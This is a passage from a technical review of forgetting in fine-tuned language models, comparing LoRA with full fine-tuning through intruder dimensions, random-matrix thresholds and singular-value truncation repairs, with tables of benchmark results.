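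Experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, suggest the opposite. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) used the same learning rates for both methods and found that LoRA kept more of CLIP's ability to classify images from other datasets. The comparison is uneven because the same learning rate produces different amounts of change in the two methods. At the lowest rate, LoRA barely learned the new task, averaging 19% accuracy.

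*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the methods more fairly by choosing the best settings for each on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% on the new task and kept 41.2% of CLIP's original accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Some of the gap in retained accuracy might close if full fine-tuning stopped at 95.2%, but lowering its learning rate wouldn't have closed all of it, because full fine-tuning kept only 55% even at the lowest rate in the experiment.

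These results don't agree on whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both learn the new task equally well. They cover different kinds of models and data, so the answer may depend on the task. They suggest that comparing methods at one learning rate each gives only weak evidence about the effect of low rank itself.

### Other explanations for LoRA's forgetting

When LoRA does forget less, the reason may be that it usually keeps the output head, or unembedding matrix, frozen. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) compared adapters trained on Korean text with the head frozen and with it trainable. In TinyLlama, a small language model, making the head trainable increased forgetting about 16-fold. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the adapter with a trainable head forgot even more than a fully fine-tuned model, but its learning rate was also ten times higher.

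The paper traces most of this damage to the output weights of tokens that never appear in the new training data. Counting intruders in the model's other matrices would not detect it. Because of this damage, a fair comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning has to train the same matrices in both. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not fine-tune the embedding matrix in their RoBERTa experiments, so their results are less open to this objection than comparisons in which only full fine-tuning changes that matrix.

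*SDC-LoRA* (2026) attributes forgetting to a different part of the update, the part that grows along the principal directions of W₀, and reduces the gradients there during training. In adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced forgetting on three general benchmarks while matching or improving performance on maths and code. By definition, an intruder isn't close to any single principal direction, but it can be a mixture of several. The directions that the two papers hold responsible for forgetting may therefore partly overlap, and neither the intruder count nor the scaling experiment measures how much.

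Intruders can't explain most of the forgetting in fully fine-tuned models, whatever their effect in LoRA models. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning often caused much more forgetting than LoRA, yet it leaves few intruders among the leading singular vectors. Most of the forgetting must come from other parts of the update, such as changes along existing strong directions or the combined effect of many weak ones.

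## Predicting when a new dominant direction appears

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions by inspecting models after training. Xie and Alanwar used random-matrix theory to calculate, from each weight matrix's pretrained singular values, how strong an update must be before it adds a new leading direction. This threshold predicts fairly well where intruder dimensions appear, but the evidence that crossing it causes forgetting is weaker.

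### A strong direction in a noise matrix

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated how adding a few rank-one matrices to a large random matrix changes its singular values and vectors. In the simplest case, the random matrix is n × n, and its entries are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/n. Its singular values run from 0 to 2. The addition is a single matrix θuvᵀ, where u and v are random unit vectors and θ is the strength.

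If θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at 2 and the leading singular vectors contain almost no trace of u or v. If θ is above 1, one singular value separates from the rest and moves to

θ + 1/θ

The squared overlap (squared cosine) between its singular vector and the added direction is

1 − 1/θ²

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the added direction |
|---|---|---|
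| 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

An added piece of strength 1.5 becomes the leading direction even though the noise matrix's largest singular value is 2, because the noise adds to the piece's output. The noise matrix turns the input v into a random vector of length about 1, roughly perpendicular to u. With θ = 2, the output for v therefore has length about √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and tilting the input slightly away from v raises this to 2.5.

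Mathematicians call this sudden change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) gives the same numbers for the eigenvalues of symmetric noise matrices.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's result also covers matrices with other spectra. Suppose a matrix has p singular values σᵢ, and c is the ratio of its shorter side to its longer side. Define

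φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

D(z) = φ(z) [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

A piece of strength θ produces a new singular value at the point z above the existing spectrum where D(z) = 1/θ². D falls as z moves away from the spectrum, so it is highest at the edge. If 1/θ² is above that maximum, the equation has no solution and no new singular value separates. The threshold is therefore

θ̄ = D(edge)^(−1/2)

For a square matrix, c is 1 and the condition simplifies to φ(z) = 1/θ. In the noise example, φ is 1 at the edge, so the threshold for θ is 1. At z = 2.5, φ is 0.5, so θ = 2 produces a new singular value of 2.5.

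Some matrices have no threshold. If every singular value equals 1, φ grows without limit near the edge, and even adding a piece of strength 0.1 moves the largest singular value to 1.05. The threshold is positive only if the singular values thin out towards the top of the spectrum.

The theorem assumes that the number of added pieces stays fixed as the matrix grows, and that their directions are random relative to the matrix. A LoRA adapter with r = 256 fits the first assumption poorly. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (2025) analyses the case where the number of pieces grows with the matrix. The squared threshold then rises by an amount roughly proportional to the cube root of the relative rank, so reducing the rank from 256 to 16 would make that increase only about 2.5 times smaller. Trained adapters also violate the second assumption, because gradients determine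 their directions.

### Applying the theory to pretrained weights

Xie and Alanwar replaced the noise matrix with a model's pretrained weight matrix. This works even if the pretrained matrix isn't random, provided the update's directions are random relative to the matrix's singular vectors.

They started from an equation that holds for any directions. For a square pretrained matrix with singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, adding θuvᵀ produces a new singular value at λ when

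(X(λ) − 1/θ)² = Φᵤ(λ)Φᵥ(λ)

Φᵤ(λ) = Σ (uᵀuᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

X(λ) = Σ (uᵀuᵢ)(vᵀvᵢ) σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

Φᵥ is the same as Φᵤ but uses the overlaps between v and vᵢ. If u and v are random, each squared overlap is about 1/p, so Φᵤ and Φᵥ both become φ. The terms in X have random signs and roughly cancel. The equation then reduces to φ(λ) = 1/θ, as in the noise example.

LoRA's update is γBA, where γ = α/r. Xie and Alanwar imagine multiplying the trained update by s and calculate the value at which its strongest piece reaches the threshold:

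s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, and the trained adapter corresponds to s = 1. If θ̄ is 3 and σ₁(BA) is 2, then s* is 1.5, so the adapter would have to be 50% stronger to create an intruder. If s* is below 1, the trained model should already have one.

The threshold θ̄ depends only on the pretrained weights, but s* also depends on σ₁(BA), which is known only after the adapter is trained. Predicting intruders before training therefore requires an estimate of how strong the update will be, for instance from an earlier run.

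Calculating θ̄ also involves a choice. A real matrix has a finite list of singular values, and φ becomes infinite at the largest one, σ₁. Using σ₁ itself as the edge would give a threshold of zero for every matrix. Xie and Alanwar instead evaluate D slightly above it, at

z₀ = σ₁(1 + ε)

They varied ε from 0.0001 to 0.03 and calculated the ratio of the largest to the smallest threshold for each matrix. The median ratio was 2.2 to 2.4 in five of the base models and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two, well below the limit of 10 they had set for calling the prediction meaningless. But even a ratio of 2.2 is large, because in their main test they count a prediction as correct if it is within a factor of two.

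The choice of edge also matters when a few pretrained singular values are already far above the others. The "full edge" starts from the largest singular value, while the "bulk edge" excludes these isolated values first. Xie and Alanwar used the full edge for their main results.

### Testing the predicted thresholds

The researchers trained 18 adapters for seven base models. Four of the models were standard transformers with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the other three were Mamba, the encoder-decoder model FLAN-T5-XL, and OLMoE, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The adapters had ranks of 16 or 256 and were trained on maths problems or general instructions. The researchers multiplied each adapter by 25 strengths covering a hundredfold range and recorded the strength at which each weight matrix first had an intruder.

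This produced 9,840 scans, each of a single matrix. Nearly two thirds came from OLMoE, but the averages give every adapter equal weight. The table compares several ways of predicting the strength at which intruders appear. It reports rank correlations across the matrices within each adapter.

| Method | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the full edge | 82% | 0.66 |
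| Threshold from the bulk edge | – | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 98% | 0.83 |
| Largest pretrained singular value instead of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Each adapter's median measured threshold | 83% | none |

The 82% figure is less impressive than it looks, because assigning every matrix the median threshold of its own adapter does slightly better. That median is only available after the scans, so it can't replace a prediction. But its accuracy shows that most matrices in an adapter have similar thresholds, which makes it easy to get within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar call this the weakest of their results.

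The ordering of the matrices is better evidence, but the main version of the theory, the full-edge threshold, did worse than a simpler rule suggested by Shuttleworth and colleagues. Under their rule, an update creates an intruder when it is stronger than the largest pretrained singular value. This rule had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the full-edge threshold. Isolated large singular values seem to cause the full-edge threshold's lower correlation. For one OLMo-2 adapter, using the bulk edge instead raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.82.

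The threshold also helped identify which matrices in the trained adapters had intruders, without any rescaling. Across 14 adapters that had matrices both with and without intruders, the mean AUC was 0.89, so on average a randomly chosen matrix with an intruder had a higher predicted risk than one without 89% of the time. The only reported baseline is a constant prediction, which always scores 0.5, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.89 comes from θ̄ and how much from the strength of the update.

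Xie and Alanwar say they wrote the study's targets into their analysis code before running the scans, though they did not use a public registry. The targets were predictions within a factor of two for 70% of matrices and a rank correlation of 0.6, and the main method met both. They chose the more accurate geometric mean only after seeing results from these adapters. On six adapters trained by other people, 99.7% of its predictions were within a factor of two. In a later batch, the figure was at least 97% on every adapter for which they report it.

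Intruders usually appeared earlier than predicted, at strengths lower by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Using the update's actual overlaps with the pretrained singular vectors removed about half of this error. Checking all the update's pieces, instead of only the strongest, removed most of the rest. Both corrections require the trained adapter. The corrections suggest that the theory is a good approximation, but that trained updates are not quite randomly positioned.

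Xie and Alanwar planned to use a perturbation theorem, like the one Zhu and colleagues used, to bound how far the leading directions can turn. They required the update's strength to be less than half the gap between singular values and hoped that at least 30% of matrices would meet this condition, but none of the 9,840 did. The theorem therefore can't rule out a large rotation in LoRA models, though this doesn't mean that one occurs.

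### The strength at which forgetting begins

To connect intruders to forgetting, Xie and Alanwar measured each model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. With a Llama adapter whose median measured threshold was 1.74, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. With a Qwen adapter whose median threshold was 3.80, perplexity rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 over the same range.

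The "knee" was the first strength at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. Across 16 adapters, the knee had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold and was usually slightly higher. This test used thresholds from the scans, not the ones calculated from pretrained weights.

Update size could explain much of this correlation. Both the threshold and the knee are multiples of the trained adapter's strength, so an adapter that is already large will tend to reach both sooner, even if intruders do no harm. In 17 of the 59 adapters in the second batch of experiments, the knee also came before the median threshold, when fewer than half of the matrices had an intruder.

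A better test holds the size of the update fixed. Xie and Alanwar divided the matrices of an adapter into those above and below their predicted thresholds, then applied updates of equal total norm to one group at a time. In the r = 256 adapter for Mistral, at twice its trained strength, updating only the 221 matrices above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while updating only those below raised it to 39.

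The two groups differ greatly in size. Mistral has 224 matrices of the adapted kinds, so the second group can have contained only three. Severe damage to three matrices may well harm a model less than damage to 221, whatever directions the updates use.

Qwen's matrices split more evenly, with 143 above their thresholds and 53 below. At four times the trained strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 for the first group and 2.69 for the second, a ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 1.5 for Llama. Xie and Alanwar consider these ratios conservative, because matching the norms pushed some matrices in the second group past their own thresholds. On the other hand, matrices with smaller weights tend to have lower thresholds, so an update of the same norm changes them proportionally more. The results support a link between intruders and forgetting, but a much weaker one than the Mistral figures suggest.

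### Synthetic updates

To find out which features of an update create an intruder, the researchers built artificial updates for about 24 Qwen matrices. Each update's norm was twice the matrix's threshold, so an update with all its energy in one direction should cross the threshold at s = 0.5.

| Directions in the update | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Random | Intruders in every matrix, at a median of s = 0.50 |
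| One | Along the top pretrained directions | No intruders |
| One | Along weaker pretrained directions | New leading singular value at about s = 0.50, but no intruder |
| Sixteen | Random | Intruders at about three times the strength needed with one direction |
| Many | Along the top pretrained directions | No intruders |

Splitting the same energy equally among 16 directions makes each one a quarter as strong, so a simple calculation predicts that intruders will appear at four times the strength. They appeared at only about three times the strength, perhaps because the strongest combination of several directions crosses the threshold first.

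The third row shows that a new leading singular value doesn't always come with a new direction. An update can strengthen a direction already present in the pretrained matrix, moving it much higher in the spectrum. The intruder count is designed to exclude this kind of change.

These tests for when an intruder forms don't show when a model forgets. An update along the top pretrained directions creates no intruders, but it could still do a lot of damage.

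### Why full fine-tuning rarely crosses the threshold

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The participation ratios of the updates were about 385 for Qwen and 345 for Llama, far above the rank of a typical adapter. The strongest piece of each update outside the leading pretrained directions had a median strength of only 0.5% of the threshold for creating an intruder in Qwen, and 0.8% in Llama. All 420 matrices were below their thresholds, and almost none had an intruder.

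They attribute this to full fine-tuning spreading its energy over many directions. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar contrast using the entropy effective rank, calculated on squared singular values. The strongest 32 directions of a full fine-tuning update had an effective rank of 27.2, compared with 12.7 for a LoRA update with r = 32.

But spreading can't explain the whole gap. If an update has a participation ratio of 385, its strongest direction must have at least 1/√385 of its norm, or about 5%. Concentrating all the energy in that direction would make it at most 20 times stronger. The measured piece was 100 to 200 times too weak to reach the threshold, so there must also be another cause. The full fine-tuning updates may have been much smaller than the LoRA updates, or their strongest directions may have been among the leading pretrained ones, which this measurement excludes.

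The updates are still much more concentrated than noise, as Altaf also found. A 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix has a participation ratio of about 2,048, computed on its squared singular values.

### Rank, learning rate and limits on update strength

The second batch of experiments helps separate the effects of rank and learning rate, which changed together in Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments. With the learning rate fixed and α = 2r, the share of Mistral matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at r = 8 to 91% at r = 256. This suggests the high-rank RoBERTa models had few intruders because of their lower learning rates, not their higher ranks.

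Changing only the learning rate had an even larger effect on the r = 256 Mistral adapter:

| Learning rate | Matrices with intruders |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

The multiplier on the adapter also affects whether intruders appear. A LoRA variant called rsLoRA divides α by √r instead of r, which makes the multiplier eight times larger at r = 64. In Qwen, this raised the share of matrices with intruders from 1% to 66%.

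Xie and Alanwar used their thresholds to limit α in each matrix, so that the strongest piece would end training at no more than 70% of the threshold. To estimate this final strength, they needed one constant from an earlier training run. The table compares this rule with halving the learning rate, again for the r = 256 Mistral adapter. General ability is measured with HellaSwag, on which the base model scored 62.6%.

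| Training | Increase in WikiText-2 perplexity | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Limits based on the thresholds | 1.77 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The rule reduced forgetting by 62% without harming the new skill, but halving the learning rate reduced forgetting more. Using the same lower α for every matrix worked about as well as setting a separate limit for each. Perplexity was 16% better with separate limits, but accuracy scores showed no clear difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the whole update rather than from knowing which matrices are closest to their thresholds.

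The thresholds may still help researchers decide when a weaker update is worth trying. In Qwen, where the update was well below most thresholds, the rule had almost no effect on forgetting. Halving the learning rate lowered the increase in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14, a small gain in absolute terms. A more direct test of the theory reversed the rule, raising α in Qwen's matrices to bring them closer to their thresholds. The increase in perplexity grew to 0.99, but raising α also made the update larger, so the test can't show that the threshold itself was responsible.

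Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, capped each singular value of the LoRA adapter at a chosen quantile of the singular values of the pretrained weights. They report less forgetting and better performance on new tasks. In an experiment with RoBERTa-base, accuracy on text from the model's pretraining data fell as the adapter's largest singular value grew.

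The paper's theoretical explanation bounds how well old knowledge survives, using the total size of the update multiplied by the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the old predictions are to changes in the weights. This bound doesn't involve a threshold, and because the eigenvalue is usually close to zero in large networks, it allows almost any amount of forgetting, including none.

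### Independent evidence

So far, only Xie and Alanwar, whose preprint appeared in July 2026, have tested the threshold directly. Other researchers have measured related quantities, and their results give mixed support to the idea that new directions cause forgetting.

*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* added a penalty that encourages LoRA to spread its energy more evenly. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with r = 896, the penalty lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.6 to 14.65, and the model fit its training data slightly better. Yet the share of the singular values in directions unlike any pretrained direction was 0.97 with the penalty and 0.96 without it. Full fine-tuning of the same matrices also put most of its strength in such directions.

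The novelty of an update's directions therefore can't explain the difference in forgetting. Their strength might, because spreading a fixed amount of energy more evenly across directions makes the strongest one weaker and may keep it below the threshold. The paper includes no test of this.

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, developed a theory based on a model's internal representations instead of the spectrum of its weights. They treat tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers of a simplified transformer, which has the same attention weights in every layer and no feed-forward blocks. In this model the tokens gather into clusters, and forgetting means that an update has moved the clusters.

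In one version, the tokens gather along the leading eigenvector u₁ of the symmetric value matrix V, which determines what information attention passes on. Let "gap" be the difference between its two largest eigenvalues. An update ΔV has a part a = u₁ᵀΔVu₁ that strengthens or weakens u₁, a part b that turns u₁ towards other directions, and a remainder E. Koubbi and colleagues prove that the cluster direction is stable if

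gap + a > 2‖b‖ + ‖E‖

The cluster moves by at most roughly the right side divided by the left. If the gap is 1, a is 0, ‖b‖ is 0.1 and ‖E‖ is 0.3, this ratio is 0.5. Doubling the gap would halve the ratio. As in Xie and Alanwar's theory, damage depends on both the update's strength and the pretrained spectrum, but here the damage grows gradually below the limit.

The theory also predicts that depth amplifies small changes. After a weak update, tokens stay near their original clusters in earlier layers but can move away in later ones. Koubbi and colleagues found a similar pattern in LoRA-tuned Qwen3-0.6B. Early in training, the model's representations differed from the original ones by more than 20% only around layer 28, if at all. By the end of training, the difference reached 20% at about layer 16.

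The experiment most relevant to the threshold added random matrices with ranks from 4 to 256 to Qwen3-0.6B. The loss on old text rose sharply once the update was large enough, but rank made no difference at equal Frobenius norm. At equal norm, the singular values of a rank-4 random update are about eight times larger than those of a rank-256 update, so the rank-4 update should cross Xie and Alanwar's threshold at about an eighth of the norm. If crossing the threshold were the main cause of forgetting, the rank-4 updates should have increased the loss more.

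Koubbi and colleagues used only one small model and didn't count intruders. Still, their result fits the output formula, which predicts that random updates of equal norm cause the same average damage, whatever their rank.

Rank did affect forgetting when Koubbi and colleagues trained the adapters. The input directions of the trained updates also overlapped with the top input direction of the value matrices more than random directions did, and this overlap grew during training for ranks of 8 and 32. The researchers think the overlap causes the forgetting, but they didn't test this by removing it. The intruder count can't detect this overlap because it uses only output directions.

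## Removing the small singular values of a full fine-tuning update

Intruder dimensions can't explain most of the forgetting in fully fine-tuned models. Abro and Tahir recovered most of these models' lost performance, and kept most of the gains, by deleting the weak directions of the update, which are those with small singular values. But halving the whole update restored nearly as much of the lost performance. The experiment therefore suggests that the gains are mostly in the strong directions, but it is weaker evidence that the damage is in the weak ones.

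### Choosing where to cut

Abro and Tahir assume that each weight delta is the sum of two parts:

ΔW = signal + noise

The signal is a small number of strong directions that help with the new task. The noise builds up because each small random batch of training examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and minimizing the training loss doesn't require undoing pushes that don't affect the new task. Abro and Tahir treat the entries of the noise as independent random numbers with standard deviation σ.

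Suppose the matrix is m × n, with n the longer side and β = m/n. For a large matrix of pure noise, the Marchenko–Pastur theorem puts every singular value at or below

edge = (1 + √β) σ√n

The singular values up to this edge form the bulk, and those clearly above it are the spikes. Abro and Tahir omit the factor √n from their formula for the edge but include it in their formula for the cut. The two formulas are comparable only when both include it, as they do here.

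Deleting everything below the edge seems natural, but Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, proved that a higher cut recovers the signal more accurately:

cut = σ√n · √[2(β + 1) + 8β/(β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1))]

For a square matrix, the edge is 2σ√n and the cut is (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.309σ√n. The formulas for a strong direction in a noise matrix explain the difference. Measure strength in units of σ√n. A signal piece of strength θ then appears with a singular value of y = θ + 1/θ, and noise tilts its singular vectors. Deleting the piece leaves a squared error of θ², while keeping it leaves

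θ² + y² − 2θy(1 − 1/θ²)

At θ = 1.5, deleting the piece gives a smaller error (2.25) than keeping it (3.33), even though its singular value of 2.17 is above the edge. At θ = 2, keeping it gives an error of 2.75 and deleting it gives 4. The two errors are equal at θ = √3, where the singular value y is 4/√3.

In practice σ is unknown, but it can be estimated from the median singular value, which almost always lies in the bulk. For a square matrix the cut is then 2.858 times the median. If the median is 0.10, σ√n is about 0.124, the edge is about 0.248 and the cut is 0.286. DG-Hard, Abro and Tahir's procedure, deletes every component of ΔW whose singular value is below the cut and adds the rest to W₀. It requires no data or training and takes at most three minutes on one GPU for their models.

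Gavish and Donoho's threshold is optimal for reconstructing the signal matrix when errors in all entries count equally. A model's abilities depend on how the update acts on the inputs that reach the layer, so the best threshold for repairing a model may be different.

### Evidence for the noise model

Abro and Tahir checked the shape of the spectrum on one matrix, an 8,192 × 3,072 feed-forward matrix from a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Thirty singular values were above the cut and the other 3,042 were at or below it. They scored the fit as 100% minus the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the singular values and the one predicted for noise. The whole update scored 93.1%, the deleted part 94.0% and the kept part 1.0%.

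The kept matrix scores 1.0% because 3,042 of its 3,072 singular values, or 99%, are zero. It would score about 1% whatever the other thirty were. Pure noise with a few spikes should score about 99% at this size, so the score of 94.0% suggests that the bulk resembles noise but has some additional structure.

A noise-like spectrum also doesn't show that the directions are random or useless. Abro and Tahir cite experiments in which deleting the weak directions of a trained weight matrix left the network's behaviour intact or improved it. They argue that this carries over to ΔW because SVD truncation is linear, but it isn't. The weak directions of W₁ generally differ from those of ΔW, and a strong component of ΔW can be small compared with W₀.

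The evidence about weak directions of W₁ is mixed. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) removed singular values from BERT, a small language model, in groups of 10%. Removing small ones before fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had little effect on final accuracy, but removing the same ones after fine-tuning reduced it severely. At least in that model, the new skill depended on weak directions of the tuned matrix.

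The weak directions of ΔW can also hold most of its energy. Across six of Abro and Tahir's fine-tuned models, an average of 93% of the energy in the feed-forward gate and up projections was below the edge. In the attention query matrices, the share was 91% for Qwen but only 2.5% for Llama. DG-Hard kept 31% of the update's norm (about 10% of its energy) for the Qwen model tuned on Winogrande, and 19% of the norm (3.5% of the energy) for the Llama model tuned on MedQA. Removing the small singular values therefore moved these models most of the way back to their starting points.

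### Results on nine benchmarks

Abro and Tahir applied DG-Hard to all 14 of their fine-tuned models, seven each from Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and tested the repaired models on the same nine benchmarks. The share of damage healed is

(repaired score − tuned score) / (original score − tuned score)

averaged over the 30 damaged cases (drops of at least three points). The share of gains kept is the equivalent average over the 55 improved cases.

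The most informative comparison is with plain weight averaging, or WiSE-FT, a method from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021):

W = (1 − α)W₀ + αW₁ = W₀ + αΔW

With α = 0.5, averaging halves every singular value of ΔW, so it shrinks the bulk and the spikes by the same factor. Abro and Tahir used α = 0.5 throughout. In the original image-classification experiments, choosing the best α improved average accuracy by at most 0.4 points over α = 0.5, but language models may be more sensitive to the choice.

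| Outcome | DG-Hard | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Damage healed | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Unchanged benchmarks not harmed by the repair | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| New-task accuracy kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |

The 4.6-point difference in healing is about the size of the reported margins of error (5.0 and 4.4 points). The 17-point difference in gains kept is much clearer. Averaging also healed more of the large losses:

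| Original drop | Cases | Healed by DG-Hard | Healed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 points | 19 | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| 10–20 points | 7 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 20–40 points | 3 | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| Over 40 points | 1 | 87.6% | 92.3% |

DG-Hard's overall lead in healing therefore comes from the mild cases, where the ratio is least reliable because its denominator is small. The average also includes recoveries beyond the original score, which count as more than 100%. For example, Qwen's Math-500 score fell from 53.2% to 44.8% after BoolQ training, and DG-Hard raised it to 61.8%, or 202% healed.

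Abro and Tahir also scored each fine-tuned model on how well it balanced its average on the nine benchmarks against its accuracy on the new task. DG-Hard scored best on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on the other. On Llama, averaging scored best on four models and DG-Hard on one, with two ties. When Abro and Tahir pooled the damaged and improved cases instead of taking a mean over benchmarks, DG-Hard was slightly ahead on Llama too.

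Deleting the bulk sometimes did new damage. Training on ReClor, a set of logic questions, barely changed Qwen's TriviaQA score, but DG-Hard lowered it to 28.9%, from 47.7% in the original model. Training on WikiQA raised Qwen's ARC-Challenge score from 86.4% to 89.9%, but DG-Hard reduced it to 78.7%. Averaging instead reduced it to 80.7%, so a model partway between two sets of weights can evidently be worse than both.

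### Comparing edits of equal size

DG-Hard removes more of the update than averaging does, so a fair comparison has to control for size. Abro and Tahir did this for two fine-tuned models, apparently by lowering the cut until DG-Hard kept about half of the update's norm. They also tested two methods that delete individual entries of ΔW instead of singular directions. TIES keeps the largest entries, and DARE (here without its usual rescaling) drops entries at random. The table gives accuracy for Qwen and Winogrande, in percent:

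| Model | Norm of ΔW kept | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 100% | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 75.2 | 89.7 |
| DG-Hard, standard cut | 31% | 87.7 | 73.9 | 85.0 | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| DG-Hard, lower cut | 50% | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 89.3 |
| Weight averaging | 50% | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 85.7 |
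| TIES | 50% | 92.7 | 87.4 | 47.3 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| DARE | 35% | 92.4 | 87.1 | 47.3 | 64.8 | 79.7 |

Every edit, including dropping entries at random, restored most of the GSM8K score. The spectral edits restored the least on ARC-Challenge, but they preserved nearly all of the gains on HellaSwag and Winogrande, while the other methods lost a large part of them. This is good evidence that what the model gained is in the directions with large singular values. The evidence that the directions with small singular values are especially harmful is weaker, because removing a similar amount of the update in other ways restored at least as much of the lost performance.

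The lower cut kept about two and a half times as much of the update's energy as the standard one, and it also did better on all four of the other benchmarks. Some of the weaker directions that the standard cut removes probably carry useful changes, because restoring only harmful noise should have made the model worse.

The output formula gives a rough way to interpret the results on healing. Let b be the mean squared change in a layer's old outputs that comes from the bulk, and s the change that comes from the spikes. Averaging, which halves the update, leaves (b + s)/4, while deleting the bulk leaves s. Averaging therefore repairs more whenever the spikes cause over a quarter of the total change. Benchmark accuracy isn't proportional to this quantity, but averaging works better on the largest drops, which suggests that the spikes cause some of the damage there. In their appendix, Abro and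 Tahir describe the large drops as "signal-side damage", which is hard to reconcile with their main claim that the damage is concentrated in the bulk.

Another experiment applied DG-Hard to only some of the matrices in Qwen fine-tuned on Winogrande. Applying it to all the feed-forward matrices raised GSM8K to 89.2%, from 57.1% for the fine-tuned model, while applying it to the standard attention matrices gave only 58.5%. Applying it to just the gate and up projections gave 87.6% while keeping 78% of the update's norm. This is the best sign that the damage is located in particular matrices and doesn't depend only on how far the whole model moves. Abro and Tahir didn't try uniformly shrinking the updates to the same feed-forward matrices, so the cause could be the bulk in those updates or their size.

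All of these tests used the repaired embedding matrices. The GSM8K score stayed low when only the embeddings and attention were repaired, so changes to the embeddings can't explain much of the loss. The same experiment on Llama and MedQA was uninformative because the GSM8K score had fallen by only 1.6 points in the main results.

### Whether the lost maths skill was gone or masked

The largest loss was in Qwen's GSM8K score, which fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. DG-Hard raised it to 81.6%, and averaging raised it to 85.9%. Both repaired models kept the full medical gain. They scored 75.5% and 75.4% on MedQA, compared with 75.3% for the fine-tuned model and 63.1% for the original.

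The recovery shows that the model can have the medical gain and the maths skill together. A different training run, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weight changes, confirms this: Qwen reached 74.9% on MedQA and kept 94.0% on GSM8K. The recovery does not show that the skill was still in the fine-tuned model, hidden by noise. Both repairs start from the original weights and add back part of the change, so the skill could have come from the original weights.

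The fine-tuned model kept some mathematical ability, since it still solved 26.4% of the Math-500 problems, which are generally harder than GSM8K's. Some of its GSM8K failures may have come from the format of its answers rather than lost mathematical ability. Reading those answers, or briefly retraining the model on the format alone, would help to separate the two explanations.

A more direct test leaves the fine-tuned weights in place. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze LoRA-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and attached a small side network that corrects the model's final internal state. A second network generated each side network without training on the model being repaired. On six models from held-out domains, this restored general performance to 93.4% of the original models' average and kept 99.5% of the performance on the new domain. The side network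 had about 0.13% as many parameters as the model, so it probably relied on abilities that the tuned model still had. But it had learned from labelled general examples, so it may have supplied some answer formats or knowledge itself.

Tang and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that attribute some losses to how a model accesses and applies knowledge it has retained. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) reports that, in a model that had forgotten a sorting task, searching for a recovery worked best along the directions of the first ten or so steps of retraining. Searching along the directions the task had used before it was forgotten worked less well. If this holds more widely, a skill can be close to recovery without being stored in the same directions as before.

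### Effects on refusals

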